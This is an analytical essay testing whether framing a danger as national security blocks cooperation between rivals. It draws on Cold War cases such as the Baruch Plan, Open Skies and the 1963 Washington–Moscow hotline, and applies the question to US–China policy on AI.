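# Security framing and US–Soviet risk reduction: the Cold War cases and what they imply for AI

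## The claim that security framing closes off cooperation

From the late 1940s until 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union each treated the other as the chief threat to its survival and prepared to fight a nuclear war. During those decades and just after, they also worked together to make such a war less likely. In 1963 they set up the hotline, a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow, and joined Britain in the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Americans told Soviet counterparts about the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorization. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules for encounters between the two navies' warships and aircraft. From 1991 the American Nunn–Lugar programme paid to secure and destroy Soviet-built weapons.

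Defence and security officials helped to build all five measures. That is evidence against the view, held by some scholars of international relations and some advocates of AI safety, that framing a danger as a matter of national security closes off cooperation with a rival. Security framing means presenting an issue as a threat to the nation's safety, for defence, intelligence or nuclear bodies to handle. American and Chinese officials now often speak of AI in this way, and many proposals for limiting its dangers require both countries to take part. If the view is right, anyone who wants such limits should keep the subject away from defence ministries. But doing so could exclude the officials best placed to strike a deal if the view is wrong or only partly right.

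### How an issue becomes a security issue

The academic origin of the claim is securitization theory, developed by a group of scholars known as the Copenhagen School. In his 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization*, the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver treated security as a speech act rather than, as was usual, a condition that a state has more or less of. A speech act is an utterance that performs an action, as a promise does. When a representative of the state calls a development a security problem, they claim a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it.

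*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) describes securitization as a process that starts when a speaker with authority argues that something faces a threat to its existence and that time is short. The thing threatened, called the referent object, is usually the state but may be anything from an individual to humanity as a whole. An audience, which may be a parliament, a voting public or a small ruling circle, then accepts or rejects the argument. If it accepts, measures such as secrecy, emergency powers or force, which would ordinarily be out of bounds, become legitimate. The term covers both the argument and its acceptance, and it applies whether the threat is real or invented.

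Wæver's clearest example was communist Eastern Europe. Party leaders could declare that social unrest or contact with the West endangered the survival of the system. The audience that mattered was the party's inner circle, and the measures ranged from repression at home to military intervention by allied states. This appeal to security failed in 1989, when nobody at the centre wanted to issue the call to order and the regimes collapsed from within.

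The reason to expect security framing to damage cooperation comes from an idea Wæver took from Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war. In war, each side must commit everything it can because the loser has to submit, and this pushes both toward extremes. Security framing brings the same pattern of challenge, resistance, escalation and victory or defeat into fields where nobody is fighting. It also hands the issue to the state, whose leaders can use the security label to take control of a question they would rather not debate. On this reasoning, a concession to the rival comes to look like a step toward defeat rather than part of a bargain.

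Desecuritization, the reverse process, moves an issue out of emergency treatment and back into ordinary politics and bargaining. Wæver preferred it, under the slogan "less security, more politics!" It is hard to do by announcement, because a minister who declares that something is no longer a threat is still talking about it in terms of threats. *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011) therefore looks at how issues leave the security sphere in practice. Sometimes another threat replaces the old one, sometimes the parties settle the underlying dispute, and sometimes an issue drops from view because the people in danger cannot make themselves heard. In the form closest to the Cold War, which the article calls "change through stabilisation", the parties begin to handle an issue in terms other than security while the larger conflict still looms.

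### What Wæver says about détente

Wæver applied the theory to East–West relations in Europe between 1960 and 1990, and his account is less bleak than the claim others have drawn from his work. Western societies were stable, so their governments worried mainly about Soviet military power. Eastern governments feared their own populations and saw almost any dealings between their societies and the West as a danger. Western politicians who wanted change in the East therefore had to seek it without provoking a security response. Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor, spoke of stabilizing the status quo in order to overcome it, meaning that if West Germany stopped threatening the Eastern regimes, they would have fewer excuses for repression. Talks on human rights, including those under the Helsinki Accords of 1975, then became a long negotiation over which contacts a regime could treat as a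 threat and which it had to tolerate.

Wæver calls this "negotiated desecuritization" and credits it with softening the Eastern systems, though not with directly bringing about the revolutions of 1989. So the theory's founder did not think that securitization rules out bargaining with a rival, even in a severe, armed rivalry, but he thought the bargaining worked by reducing the range of issues treated as security matters. His evidence comes from political and social exchange, and he says little more about military threats than that the nuclear stand-off contained them. An agreement between two navies about how their destroyers should behave concerns an issue that détente left securitized, and he does not settle whether rivals can cooperate on such issues.

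A defender of the claim could also call every successful negotiation an instance of desecuritization, and then no case could count against the claim. A fair test needs some sign of desecuritization other than the agreement itself, such as a change in how leaders describe the rival or a transfer of the issue from the defence ministry to another body.

### Sears on why great powers fail to protect humanity

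The most developed version of the claim comes from Nathan Sears's 2023 University of Toronto dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*. Macrosecuritization is securitization on behalf of something larger than a state, though it need not unite rival states. Jacobsen, Wæver and Gad, in *Greenland in Arctic Security*, describe the Cold War as a macrosecuritization between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, with each bloc defending more than its member states. Sears studied the case where the referent object is humanity, and asked why states so rarely take extraordinary action against dangers that could destroy civilization or the species.

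His answer starts from the fact that no world authority can speak and act for humanity, so this happens only if the great powers do it together. Within each of them, two narratives about the danger compete. In one, the technology itself threatens everybody, and safety lies in mutual restraint and limits on sovereignty. In the other, the national narrative, the threat is a rival who may get the technology first, and safety lies in deterrence and national strength. When the national narrative wins, fear of the other state outweighs fear of the shared danger, and macrosecuritization fails.

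Sears named three variables that decide which narrative prevails. The first is how stable the distribution of power is among states. The second is the power and interests of the people who make the security argument, and their hold over the domestic audience. The third is what political leaders believe about the threat. He examined three cases in detail: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, which ended with the failure of the Baruch Plan; the Biological Weapons Convention, negotiated between 1968 and 1972; and AI since 2014.

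The dissertation's wider survey covers ten dangers, including the ozone hole, nuclear proliferation, climate change and the loss of biodiversity, and it includes several full or partial successes. One is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States and the Soviet Union reached in the middle of the Cold War, so Sears's own record shows that rivalry does not always defeat a common effort. His theory is conditional. He also used a very strict standard, counting as failure any response too weak to reduce or neutralize the danger to humankind. The hotline failed by that standard because it left the missiles in place. Sears's verdict on the Baruch Plan therefore does not answer the narrower question of whether two enemies can lower the odds of an accidental war.

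Other researchers explain the same failures mainly by causes other than framing. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears but adds other causes. According to the author's summary, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, people in the 1940s disagreed about whether the bomb threatened humanity at all. Truman was half persuaded of the need for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time the danger was plain, institutions had grown up around the weapons. It is also easy to put off worrying about a catastrophe that is unlikely in any one year, whatever officials call it. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov emphasize the tendency of policy makers in a world of sovereign states to "eternalize" such threats,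 which they trace through the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987–1992.

Speaking for humanity may not be the safe alternative either. In *Existential security*, a response to an earlier essay by Sears, Hobson and Corry (2023) doubt that the language of security changes its character when the thing to be protected grows from a state to humanity. That language developed alongside national security institutions in the 1940s and after, and it may bring emergency powers and the division into "us" and "them" with it. Somebody also has to decide what humanity's interest is, and Hobson and Corry fear that a global security elite would do so and present the interests of the strongest states as everyone's.

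### The argument applied to AI

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay predicting that AI would soon surpass human abilities and that the American government would have to take charge of building it. "Superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win," he wrote. A critique of the essay, based on Sears's theory, circulated among AI safety advocates the same year and is probably the plainest statement of the claim as applied to AI.

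The critic first identified the parts of the speech act. The essay mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times, so the referent object is the United States, or at most the free world. Of its seven uses of "existential", only one clearly concerns the danger AI poses to the human species, while three concern an "existential race" with China, so the threat is China. The exceptional measure is a secret state programme that Aschenbrenner called the Project.

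The argument continues that if national survival depends on being first, a pause, a moratorium or a joint international programme is unthinkable, and a race begins even if the rival is not racing. Aschenbrenner had argued that a comfortable American lead would buy time for safety work. The critic replied that governments do not use a lead that way once they believe survival is at stake. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb effort had failed, and Americans armed themselves against a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. To slow down later, Washington would have to desecuritize AI after securitizing it to get ahead. The critic added that the essay was not a neutral forecast, because persuading officials that a race is inevitable helps to start one.

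Word counts show how Aschenbrenner framed the subject, but they cannot show how that framing affected any government. For that, the critic relied on history, above all the Baruch Plan. Yet the critic also argued for cooperation on security grounds. If AI threatened to make nuclear deterrents useless, each power might attack to stop the other from gaining that capability. Both would then have a reason to forgo the technology and to monitor each other closely enough to confirm that neither was developing it. This argument for restraint rests entirely on national survival, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that security framing closes off cooperation.

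Evidence on how American institutions talk about AI is mixed too. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 texts from government bodies, technical organizations and the press. Some government texts name an adversary and call for urgent action. Others, such as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, describe risks that need regulation and safety margins without naming an enemy, though they still say national security is at stake. The two researchers conclude that national and global framings often clash but can coexist, and they favour managing risks over naming threats. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews 62 academic publications along with policy documents, and cites critics who argue that the Cold War framing undermines joint research and regulation. It surveys scholars' arguments and does not measure how much cooperation was lost.

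### Cooperation with an enemy as defence policy

Well before anyone wrote of securitization, a group of American strategists had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin gave what became the standard definition of arms control, calling it an "enlargement on the scope of military strategy". They wrote that the military relation between enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition", because both want to avoid a war that neither seeks, to spend less on the arms competition, and to limit the damage if war comes. The analyst Michael Krepon reproduces their definition in *Defining Arms Control* (2009), a post on Arms Control Wonk, alongside rival definitions from the same years. In one of these, Henry Kissinger called for an equilibrium between retaliatory forces, reached "free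 of sentimentality". He too treated arms control as part of security policy.

Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a reprint of a 1960 essay, had already laid out the reasoning, starting from the problem of surprise attack. If whoever strikes first in a nuclear war does much better than whoever strikes second, a government that prefers peace may still attack because it fears that the other is about to. The other government, seeing this, then has more reason to fear an attack.

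Suppose a state is deciding whether to attack or wait. Let P be the value it puts on continued peace, F the value of a war it starts, S the value of a war in which the enemy strikes first, and p its estimate of the chance that the enemy will strike. Attacking yields F, and waiting yields (1 − p)P + pS, so attacking is better when p is greater than (P − F)/(P − S). With invented values of 0 for peace, −50 for striking first and −100 for being struck, the state attacks once it thinks an enemy strike more likely than not. If both sides protect their missiles so well that striking first is worth only −90, the threshold rises to 90 percent, so each state is safer when its enemy's weapons are harder to destroy.

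The theory's central claim is that a nation can serve its own defence by protecting its rival's forces, or by giving the rival better warning and firmer control over the rival's weapons. Schelling listed other shared interests: avoiding false alarms and panic, keeping third parties from dragging both sides into war, and saving money on efforts that cancel each other out. "This common interest does not depend on trust and good faith," he wrote. He thought open distrust might even help, because pretending to trust the other side muddles the analysis. He hoped the approach might eventually win over the armed services.

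The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, drew two postulates from this body of work: hostile states almost always have important military interests in common, and arms control is part of security policy, not an alternative to it. He also noted their limits. If the adversary is bent on expansion, good military policy and good arms control diverge, since a state may then want the enemy's missiles to be vulnerable. And the great advances in arms control came when Gorbachev was changing the Soviet Union from within, which suggests that domestic politics in Moscow mattered more than clever theory. Jervis recalls that in the 1950s, when memories of McCarthyism were fresh, anyone who spoke of common interests with the Soviet Union risked looking soft on Communism. Security framing did make cooperation harder to propose, and the theorists responded by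 proposing it in security terms. *The emergence of cooperation* (2009) credits this American community of experts with a key role in creating the shared international understanding and practice of nuclear arms control.

Schelling and Sears disagree less than it seems. Both keep survival at the centre. Sears blamed a national narrative in which the other state is the threat. Schelling also treated the nation as the thing to protect, but he added a second threat, a war that neither government wants. Whether officials describe the danger as the rival state or as an unwanted war may therefore matter more than whether they use the word "security".

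### Three versions of the claim and the evidence against each

People who say that security framing closes off cooperation can mean different things. In the absolute version of the claim, security framing always prevents cooperation with a rival. In the probabilistic version, it makes cooperation less likely. In the depth version, it blocks agreements that require large sacrifices but still allows narrow ones.

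One good counterexample is enough to refute the claim that security framing always closes off cooperation. It needs to be a measure that the two rivals adopted while each still treated the other as a grave threat, and that officials defended at the time on national security grounds. A speech made years later is not sufficient evidence of their reasoning, because by then people wanted credit for the measure.

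A single success is weak evidence against the probabilistic version of the claim. Stronger evidence would be that security-framed proposals succeeded as often as proposals on similar dangers that scientists, diplomats or humanitarian groups put forward in other terms. The Cold War offers few cases for this comparison because almost everything to do with nuclear weapons was framed as a security matter. The sample also has to include failed proposals and the arguments that defeated them. If defence officials repeatedly stopped measures by arguing that the measures would help the enemy, that would support the probabilistic version even though other measures got through.

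Testing the depth version requires a measure of depth that does not depend on the outcome. A reasonable measure is how much each side gave up compared with what it would have done anyway: weapons it wanted to build, tests it wanted to run, secrets that inspectors might see. A security-framed agreement in which active rivals both gave up a lot would count against this version. It would be supported if such agreements succeeded only where both sides gave up little. Schelling gives a reason to doubt that narrow proposals are always easier to agree on. When negotiators cut a proposal into small pieces, each piece tends to favour one side, whereas in a large package the advantages can cancel out. A narrow proposal may therefore fail because there is nothing to trade against it.

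### What a single case can show

How far the Cold War cases test this claim depends on what counts as security framing. Securitization in the strict sense requires a claim of existential threat, an audience that accepts it, and measures outside the normal rules. Historians can often establish only the looser fact that a defence ministry, a navy or a weapons laboratory ran the policy. Naval officers who agree on signals to prevent collisions, for example, may be doing routine professional work, without anyone claiming that the nation's survival depends on it. Such a case shows that a security establishment can cooperate with its opposite number, but it is not direct evidence of what happens after a leader has declared an existential threat.

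It is not always easy to tell whether an issue has left the security sphere. *Reconstructing desecuritisation* describes securitizations that have become so settled in institutions that nobody needs to restate them. By the 1960s an American admiral did not have to argue that the Soviet Union was dangerous, because budgets, secrecy rules and war plans were already based on that assumption. If nobody mentioned the threat in a particular negotiation, the issue may have left the security sphere, or everyone may have taken the threat for granted. To tell which, one needs to know who spoke for the measure and in what words, what they said was in danger, and whether they asked for anything out of the ordinary. The objections matter as much, because an opponent's attack on the measure as a gift to the enemy is good evidence that the issue was still securitized.

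If officials presented a measure as vital to national security and the rival then agreed to it, security framing does not always close off cooperation. But such a case doesn't show that the framing brought the agreement about. A recent crisis might have frightened both leaders into acting, or the measure might have demanded so little that any argument would have won support for it. Showing that the framing helped would take evidence that it changed people's minds, such as a senator voting for a treaty after the military chiefs endorsed it, or evidence that a similar proposal failed for lack of such backing.

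The same caution applies to the failures that Sears and the critic of Aschenbrenner rely on. Intense rivalry leads governments both to describe a technology as a weapon against the other side and to refuse agreements, so the rivalry alone may explain a refusal that accompanies such framing. Sears's own first variable, the stability of the balance of power, could likewise affect both the framing and the refusal. Separating the effects of rivalry and framing would require cases in which the rivalry stayed about the same while the framing changed, or in which officials who feared the same enemy disagreed about whether a measure would make their country safer.

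## Attempts that failed, 1946 to 1960

Nearly two decades of proposals failed before the agreements of the 1960s. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control. In 1955 President Eisenhower offered to let Soviet aircraft photograph American territory if American aircraft could photograph the Soviet Union. In 1958 experts from both alliances met in Geneva to discuss how to prevent a surprise attack. Officials on both sides judged all three ideas by their effect on national security, so security framing may have prevented a deal in each case. But each idea also involved opening closed territory to foreign observers, and each came when the two militaries had different strengths. The proposals might have failed for either reason, however officials had described them.

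### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the General Assembly of the new United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses. The American proposal began with a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, with J. Robert Oppenheimer as its leading physicist. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the board thought inspection alone would not work, so it proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed.

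Truman gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier. The consultants had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Baruch, however, made punishment central to his plan. In his speech to the Commission on 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he proposed that the Authority own or manage all atomic activities "potentially dangerous to world security", and license and inspect the rest. Its inspectors would have free access to every country. Because only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, finding one run by anyone else would prove cheating.

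Under the Baruch Plan, states would agree in advance on penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the penalties. Baruch argued that a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within a year, which was too soon for a long debate about how to respond. Once the control system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

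Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons first and leaving measures to check compliance until afterward. Every state would renounce the weapons and destroy its stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The Soviet position later shifted slightly, as the historian David Holloway recounts in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In November, after a scientific adviser warned that Moscow seemed to oppose any verification, Stalin approved a proposal by his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had its veto. At the end of December the Commission endorsed Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no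 further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

### Why neither side could accept the other's terms

American military leaders argued for international control on national security grounds before Baruch took up the subject. Early in 1946 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that atomic weapons were most effective against countries with centralized industry. They argued that the United States was such a country and should lead in establishing controls before its monopoly ended. They knew of no sure defence against the bomb and expected an arms race if control failed.

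In the same memorandum they doubted that control could work. Any country with atomic power plants would be close to having a bomb and could divert material gradually without inspectors noticing. No great power was likely to trust foreign inspectors' reports, and letting foreigners into American plants would expose industrial secrets. Even an excellent system would fall short, since "ninety-nine percent effectiveness is no guarantee".

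Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, argues that efforts to protect humanity from nuclear war will succeed only if states see them as serving their own national security. The Joint Chiefs saw international control that way and the attempt still failed, so this condition, even if necessary, is not sufficient. The reasoning that led them to support control also led them to attach conditions that were very hard to meet. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff for military affairs, told Baruch to accept no limit on bomb production until the Allies had ratified peace treaties with their former enemies and inspection had proved itself in tests. State Department minutes of an August meeting show that Baruch's own team had still not settled whether any bombs should remain in the world. One admiral at the meeting worried that the public believed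 the United States had already agreed to destroy its bombs.

The bomb mattered to these officials because American troops were going home while a large Soviet army remained in Europe. The Soviet government had its own reasons to refuse Baruch's plan. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Molotov publicly condemned the plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly. In private, a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, told one of Baruch's aides that the Soviet Union wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside".

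The two proposals also put similar steps in opposite orders. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would destroy their bombs first and find out afterwards whether they could detect a secret Soviet programme. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would open its uranium resources to a survey at the start, while the Americans kept their bombs until a late stage. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have walked out halfway having given up very little. Baruch was also asking Moscow to start by disclosing information on its raw materials, although the U.S. Joint Chiefs had advised against exchanging any such information for the time being.

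This difficulty would have existed even if nobody had used the language of national security. Only one side had bombs to give up, and under either timetable one side would have been exposed while it waited for the other to do its part. Baruch also presented his plan as a matter for the whole world, telling the Commission that it had to choose "World Peace or World Destruction" and that its members represented the peoples of the world. Sears counts 1946 as a case in which the national narrative defeated this kind of appeal. That describes what happened, but the order of the steps and the imbalance in weapons may explain both the narrative and the refusal.

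Baruch's stress on security probably did some damage by leading him to make abolition of the veto a central demand. Zaidi and Dafoe think abolition was strategically almost worthless, since the only real sanction against a great power was war. Dropping the demand would have removed one Soviet objection but probably would not have changed the result. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning several causes were each enough to produce it, and they find that by the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Gromyko wrote much later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

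### Did disagreement about the danger lock the bomb in?

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* puts more weight on the early disagreement over whether the bomb threatened humanity, which lasted until institutions had formed around the weapon. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when it is new, but its effects are still in dispute then.

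The article gives another reason why nuclear weapons have lasted. Many people believe that the weapons make major wars rarer but far more destructive if they happen. Each generation gets most of the benefit and passes much of the risk to its descendants, who then face the same choice.

The first part of this argument fits Stalin better than it fits Washington. Mian and Pelopidas (2022) argue that the people who began developing nuclear weapons understood from the beginning that it could end in catastrophe. They cite a memorandum that Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, gave Truman in April 1945, before the first test. The Joint Chiefs also thought a relatively small number of bombs could kill millions of people, but they were thinking of the danger to the United States. They concluded that until controls existed, the country needed forward bases and a force ready to strike back.

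Even if Truman and Stalin had both believed the bomb threatened all of humanity, they would still have had to decide whether the Americans disarmed first or the Soviets opened up to inspection first. Agreement about the danger would have given them a stronger reason to look for a solution, but fear of the weapon might also have made each less willing to be the one without it.

The dates also complicate the lock-in argument. The United States still had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, so there was little to dismantle, but the bomb already had a political and military role. Time reported in May 1946 that American officials, like much of the world, saw it as a restraint on Soviet power politics, and the Soviet crash programme was by then nine months old. The belief that the bomb kept an enemy in check was therefore an obstacle before the Commission first met. This supports the second part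 of the argument, about the weapon's perceived usefulness, more than the first.

### Open Skies

If the main obstacle in 1946 was the lack of an agreed danger, talks about a danger that both sides recognized should have gone better. Surprise attack was an obvious candidate. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union without warning in June 1941, and Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor that December. By 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons.

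At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and then let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. Under this plan, neither could easily prepare a large attack without the other noticing, and each could reassure the other that it was not preparing one. The idea came from a panel that Nelson Rockefeller, an assistant to the president, had assembled at the Marine base at Quantico, Virginia. It appealed to Cold War strategists partly because they expected to gain from either answer. If Moscow accepted, they would learn a great deal about a closed country, and if it refused, it would look as if it had something to hide.

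The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, seemed interested in the plan, but Eisenhower later said that Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, told him after the session that it was simply a way to spy on the Soviet Union.

His suspicion was reasonable. The exchange was formally equal, but Soviet intelligence could already learn much about American bases from maps and newspapers, while the Americans knew little about where Soviet forces were. Secrecy also hid how few long-range bombers the Soviet Union had. The Americans could use aerial photographs to reassure themselves that no attack was coming, but also to choose targets for their bombers. Eisenhower had approved development of the U-2 spy plane in 1954, and it began flying over Soviet territory without permission in July 1956. Bulganin later also objected that the plan left out forces and bases in allied countries and did not reduce anybody's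 weapons.

Schelling's reasoning about surprise attack makes Khrushchev's objection to Open Skies stronger than the Americans acknowledged at the time, because bombers on the ground are easier to destroy once the other side knows where they are. The plan might have reduced the fear of a secret build-up but made a first strike against the weaker side more tempting.

Khrushchev rejected the measure because he thought it would help the enemy, which is what the probabilistic version of the claim predicts. But he objected to a particular kind of intrusion, and a real imbalance in bombers and information gave his objection force. In November 1956 his government offered to allow aerial photography over a zone reaching 800 kilometres on either side of the line between the two alliances in Europe. The offer would have kept nearly all Soviet territory closed, and the two governments never agreed on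 which areas to open.

### The Surprise Attack Conference

In 1958 Eisenhower and Khrushchev agreed to give the problem of surprise attack to experts. On 10 November, delegations from the United States, Britain, France, Canada and Italy met in Geneva with delegations from the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Romania and Albania. William Foster, a former deputy secretary of defense, led an American team of scientists, military officers and others. Vasily Kuznetsov, a senior Soviet diplomat, led the Soviet team. Earlier that year a separate conference of experts in Geneva had agreed on methods for detecting nuclear tests, and Western governments hoped a technical approach would work again.

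The Western delegations wanted to identify the missiles, aircraft and submarines that could be used in a surprise attack, and then work out which instruments and inspectors could give warning of one. The Soviet side focused first on the deployment of armies and the political situation in Europe. It offered observation posts at ports, railway junctions and main roads, along with a limited zone for aerial photography, but tied them to cuts in foreign troops in Europe and a ban on nuclear weapons in both German states. Western delegates answered that troop cuts and the status of Germany were political questions outside the scope of a technical conference. The Soviet delegates saw observation without force reductions as a repeat of the Open Skies proposal.

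The conference adjourned on 18 December without an agreed report and never met again. In *Nuclear Hotlines*, Miller (2020) quotes the historian Jeremi Suri's description of it as an exercise in "futility and frustration" and attributes the failed arms control efforts of these years to the two governments' different objectives and perceptions of the risks. A suggestion the same year for a direct communications link also failed.

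Both governments said they wanted to prevent surprise attack, but they had different attacks in mind. The Americans feared a nuclear strike from a closed country, while the Soviets pointed to American bombers near their borders and a rearmed West Germany. Each side's remedy would also have hurt the other. Withdrawing foreign troops would have weakened NATO, which relied on American forces in Europe, and close observation of missile sites would have revealed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than Khrushchev implied.

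Security framing does not easily explain this failure, because the same rivals had reached technical agreement on test detection a few months earlier. The experts in those earlier talks had a narrower question that they could answer without deciding who was likely to attack whom.

The argument over aerial photography changed in 1960. In May Soviet air defences shot down an American U-2, and a summit in Paris collapsed soon afterwards. In August the United States recovered its first film from a reconnaissance satellite. Satellite photographs could not show the inside of a building or resolve what counted as preparation for an attack, but they gave the United States a means of verification that did not require Khrushchev to let American aircraft in.

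## The 1963 hotline

The first arms control agreement between Washington and Moscow set up a telegraph link between the two heads of government. Their representatives signed it in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, when the leaders had struggled to get messages to each other. Unlike the later agreements that satellites made easier to check, it required no verification.

### Slow and contradictory letters

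In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy put a naval blockade around the island, and he and Khrushchev exchanged letters while their forces prepared for war. The letters went through ordinary diplomatic channels, and Time reported that some exchanges took as long as seven hours. At one point Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev, and Miller describes them basing decisions on guesses about what Moscow intended. Neither leader wanted a nuclear war, but either could have brought one closer by acting on an outdated or misread message.

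Kennedy had not expected communications to be a weak point. At a news conference on 23 July 1962, a reporter asked whether he planned a direct line for emergencies. He said he did not, because "the problem is not, at the present time, communications" but a difference of viewpoint (reproduced in Realtime1960s' *President Kennedy Wants No Direct Telephone Line to Khrushchev*). His negotiators had proposed such a link three months earlier.

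### Separating the link from disarmament

Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, trace the idea of a hotline to 1958, when Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American magazine *Parade*, both proposed it to officials in Washington. Nothing came of it then, but Gorkin raised it with Khrushchev and Kennedy in 1960, and both showed interest. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, recommended offering Khrushchev a telephone line at their Vienna summit in June 1961, but nobody brought it up there.

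In April 1962 the United States gave the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva a draft treaty that included "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government. On 16 July the Soviet Union added a similar clause to its own draft. Both governments had therefore endorsed a link on paper before the Cuban crisis, but only as part of plans for general and complete disarmament. According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet clause was not separable from the rest of the Soviet programme. Leaders would therefore have had to agree to abolish their armed forces before they could set up a telegraph line.

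On 12 December 1962, two months after the crisis, the United States gave the committee a working paper titled *Reduction of the Risk of War Through Accident, Miscalculation, or Failure of Communication*. American officials argued in it that governments can easily see provocation where none was intended, or mistake an accident or an unauthorized act for a deliberate one. They warned that in a crisis "erroneous assessments may dictate a rapid and disproportionate response". They proposed several remedies, including the link, and said the committee could adopt them together or separately.

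The Soviet Union accepted the link on 5 April 1963. Miller writes that this surprised officials in Washington, who attributed it to the Cuban crisis. Charles Stelle and Semyon Tsarapkin, the two countries' chief delegates in Geneva, began private talks four days later and signed a memorandum on 20 June. Kennedy had defended the link in his American University speech on 10 June as a way to avoid misreading the other side's actions in a crisis.

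The American argument was about national security from the start. In the working paper, officials reserved the link for emergencies such as a military crisis that might threaten "the security of either of the states involved". They warned of a war that neither government wanted and that endangered both countries equally. Schelling had reasoned the same way about surprise attack. In the 1950s, Moscow had also spoken of accidental war.

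This framing hardly changed between April 1962, when the proposal stalled, and April 1963, when it succeeded. By then, both leaders had been through the Cuban crisis, and the United States was offering the link separately from disarmament. So security framing did not prevent the agreement, but it probably did not cause it either. Neither Miller nor Simon and Simon describe any resistance from either country's armed forces, which makes the hotline an easier case than a measure whose supporters had to overcome military objections.

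### How the link worked

The two governments chose teletype for the hotline. An operator typed a message on one machine, and another printed it at the far end. Kennedy did not want a telephone because he feared that a few heated words might lead to war. An interpreter could also make a mistake, and a leader on the telephone has little time to think about his answer.

Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), messages went over a telegraph circuit from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier let the operators at each end coordinate, and it carried the messages if the cable failed. Each leader wrote in his own language, and the receiving side translated. The Soviet Union therefore gave the United States four sets of Russian teleprinters, and the United States gave the Soviet Union four English ones, each with a year's supply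 of spare parts.

The United States also sold the Soviet Union four sets of encoding equipment. Each government prepared the tapes that set the code for its own outgoing messages, and the embassies delivered them. The Soviet Union paid the rent on the circuit between Moscow and Helsinki, the United States paid for the stretch between Washington and London, and they split the cost of the stretch between London and Helsinki.

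The American terminal was in the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon, so a defence body ran the president's link to the Kremlin. The red telephone in the Oval Office is a myth (Arms Control Association, *Hotline Agreements*). An August 1963 press report cited Soviet sources who placed the Moscow terminal near Khrushchev's office (Realtime1960s, *moscow washington hot line up and running*). On 30 August the Americans sent the first test message, the "quick brown fox" sentence and the ten digits, which together used every letter and number on the keyboard. Operators tested the line every day after that.

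Translation took longer than transmission. A Soviet message reached Washington at 10:15 a.m. on 8 June 1967, according to State Department records in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*. A translator had put it into English at sight by 10:28, a rough written version followed at 10:34, and the official translation was ready at 12:35.

The governments have updated the equipment several times. In 1971 they agreed to add two satellite circuits, one American and one Soviet, which began operating in January 1978. Under a companion agreement on nuclear accidents, each side could also use the hotline to notify the other of events it might misunderstand, such as missile launches. The hotline gained fax machines, which could send maps and drawings, in 1986 and email in 2008. Other rivals copied the idea, including the United States and China, which agreed on a hotline in 1998.

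### Why it cost each side so little

The Baruch Plan and Open Skies would both have opened Soviet territory to foreign observers, but the hotline required no such access. Neither government had to reveal the size or position of its forces or give up any weapons or tests. The hotline's codes protected only messages meant for the other side, so neither government had to share the ciphers it used for military traffic.

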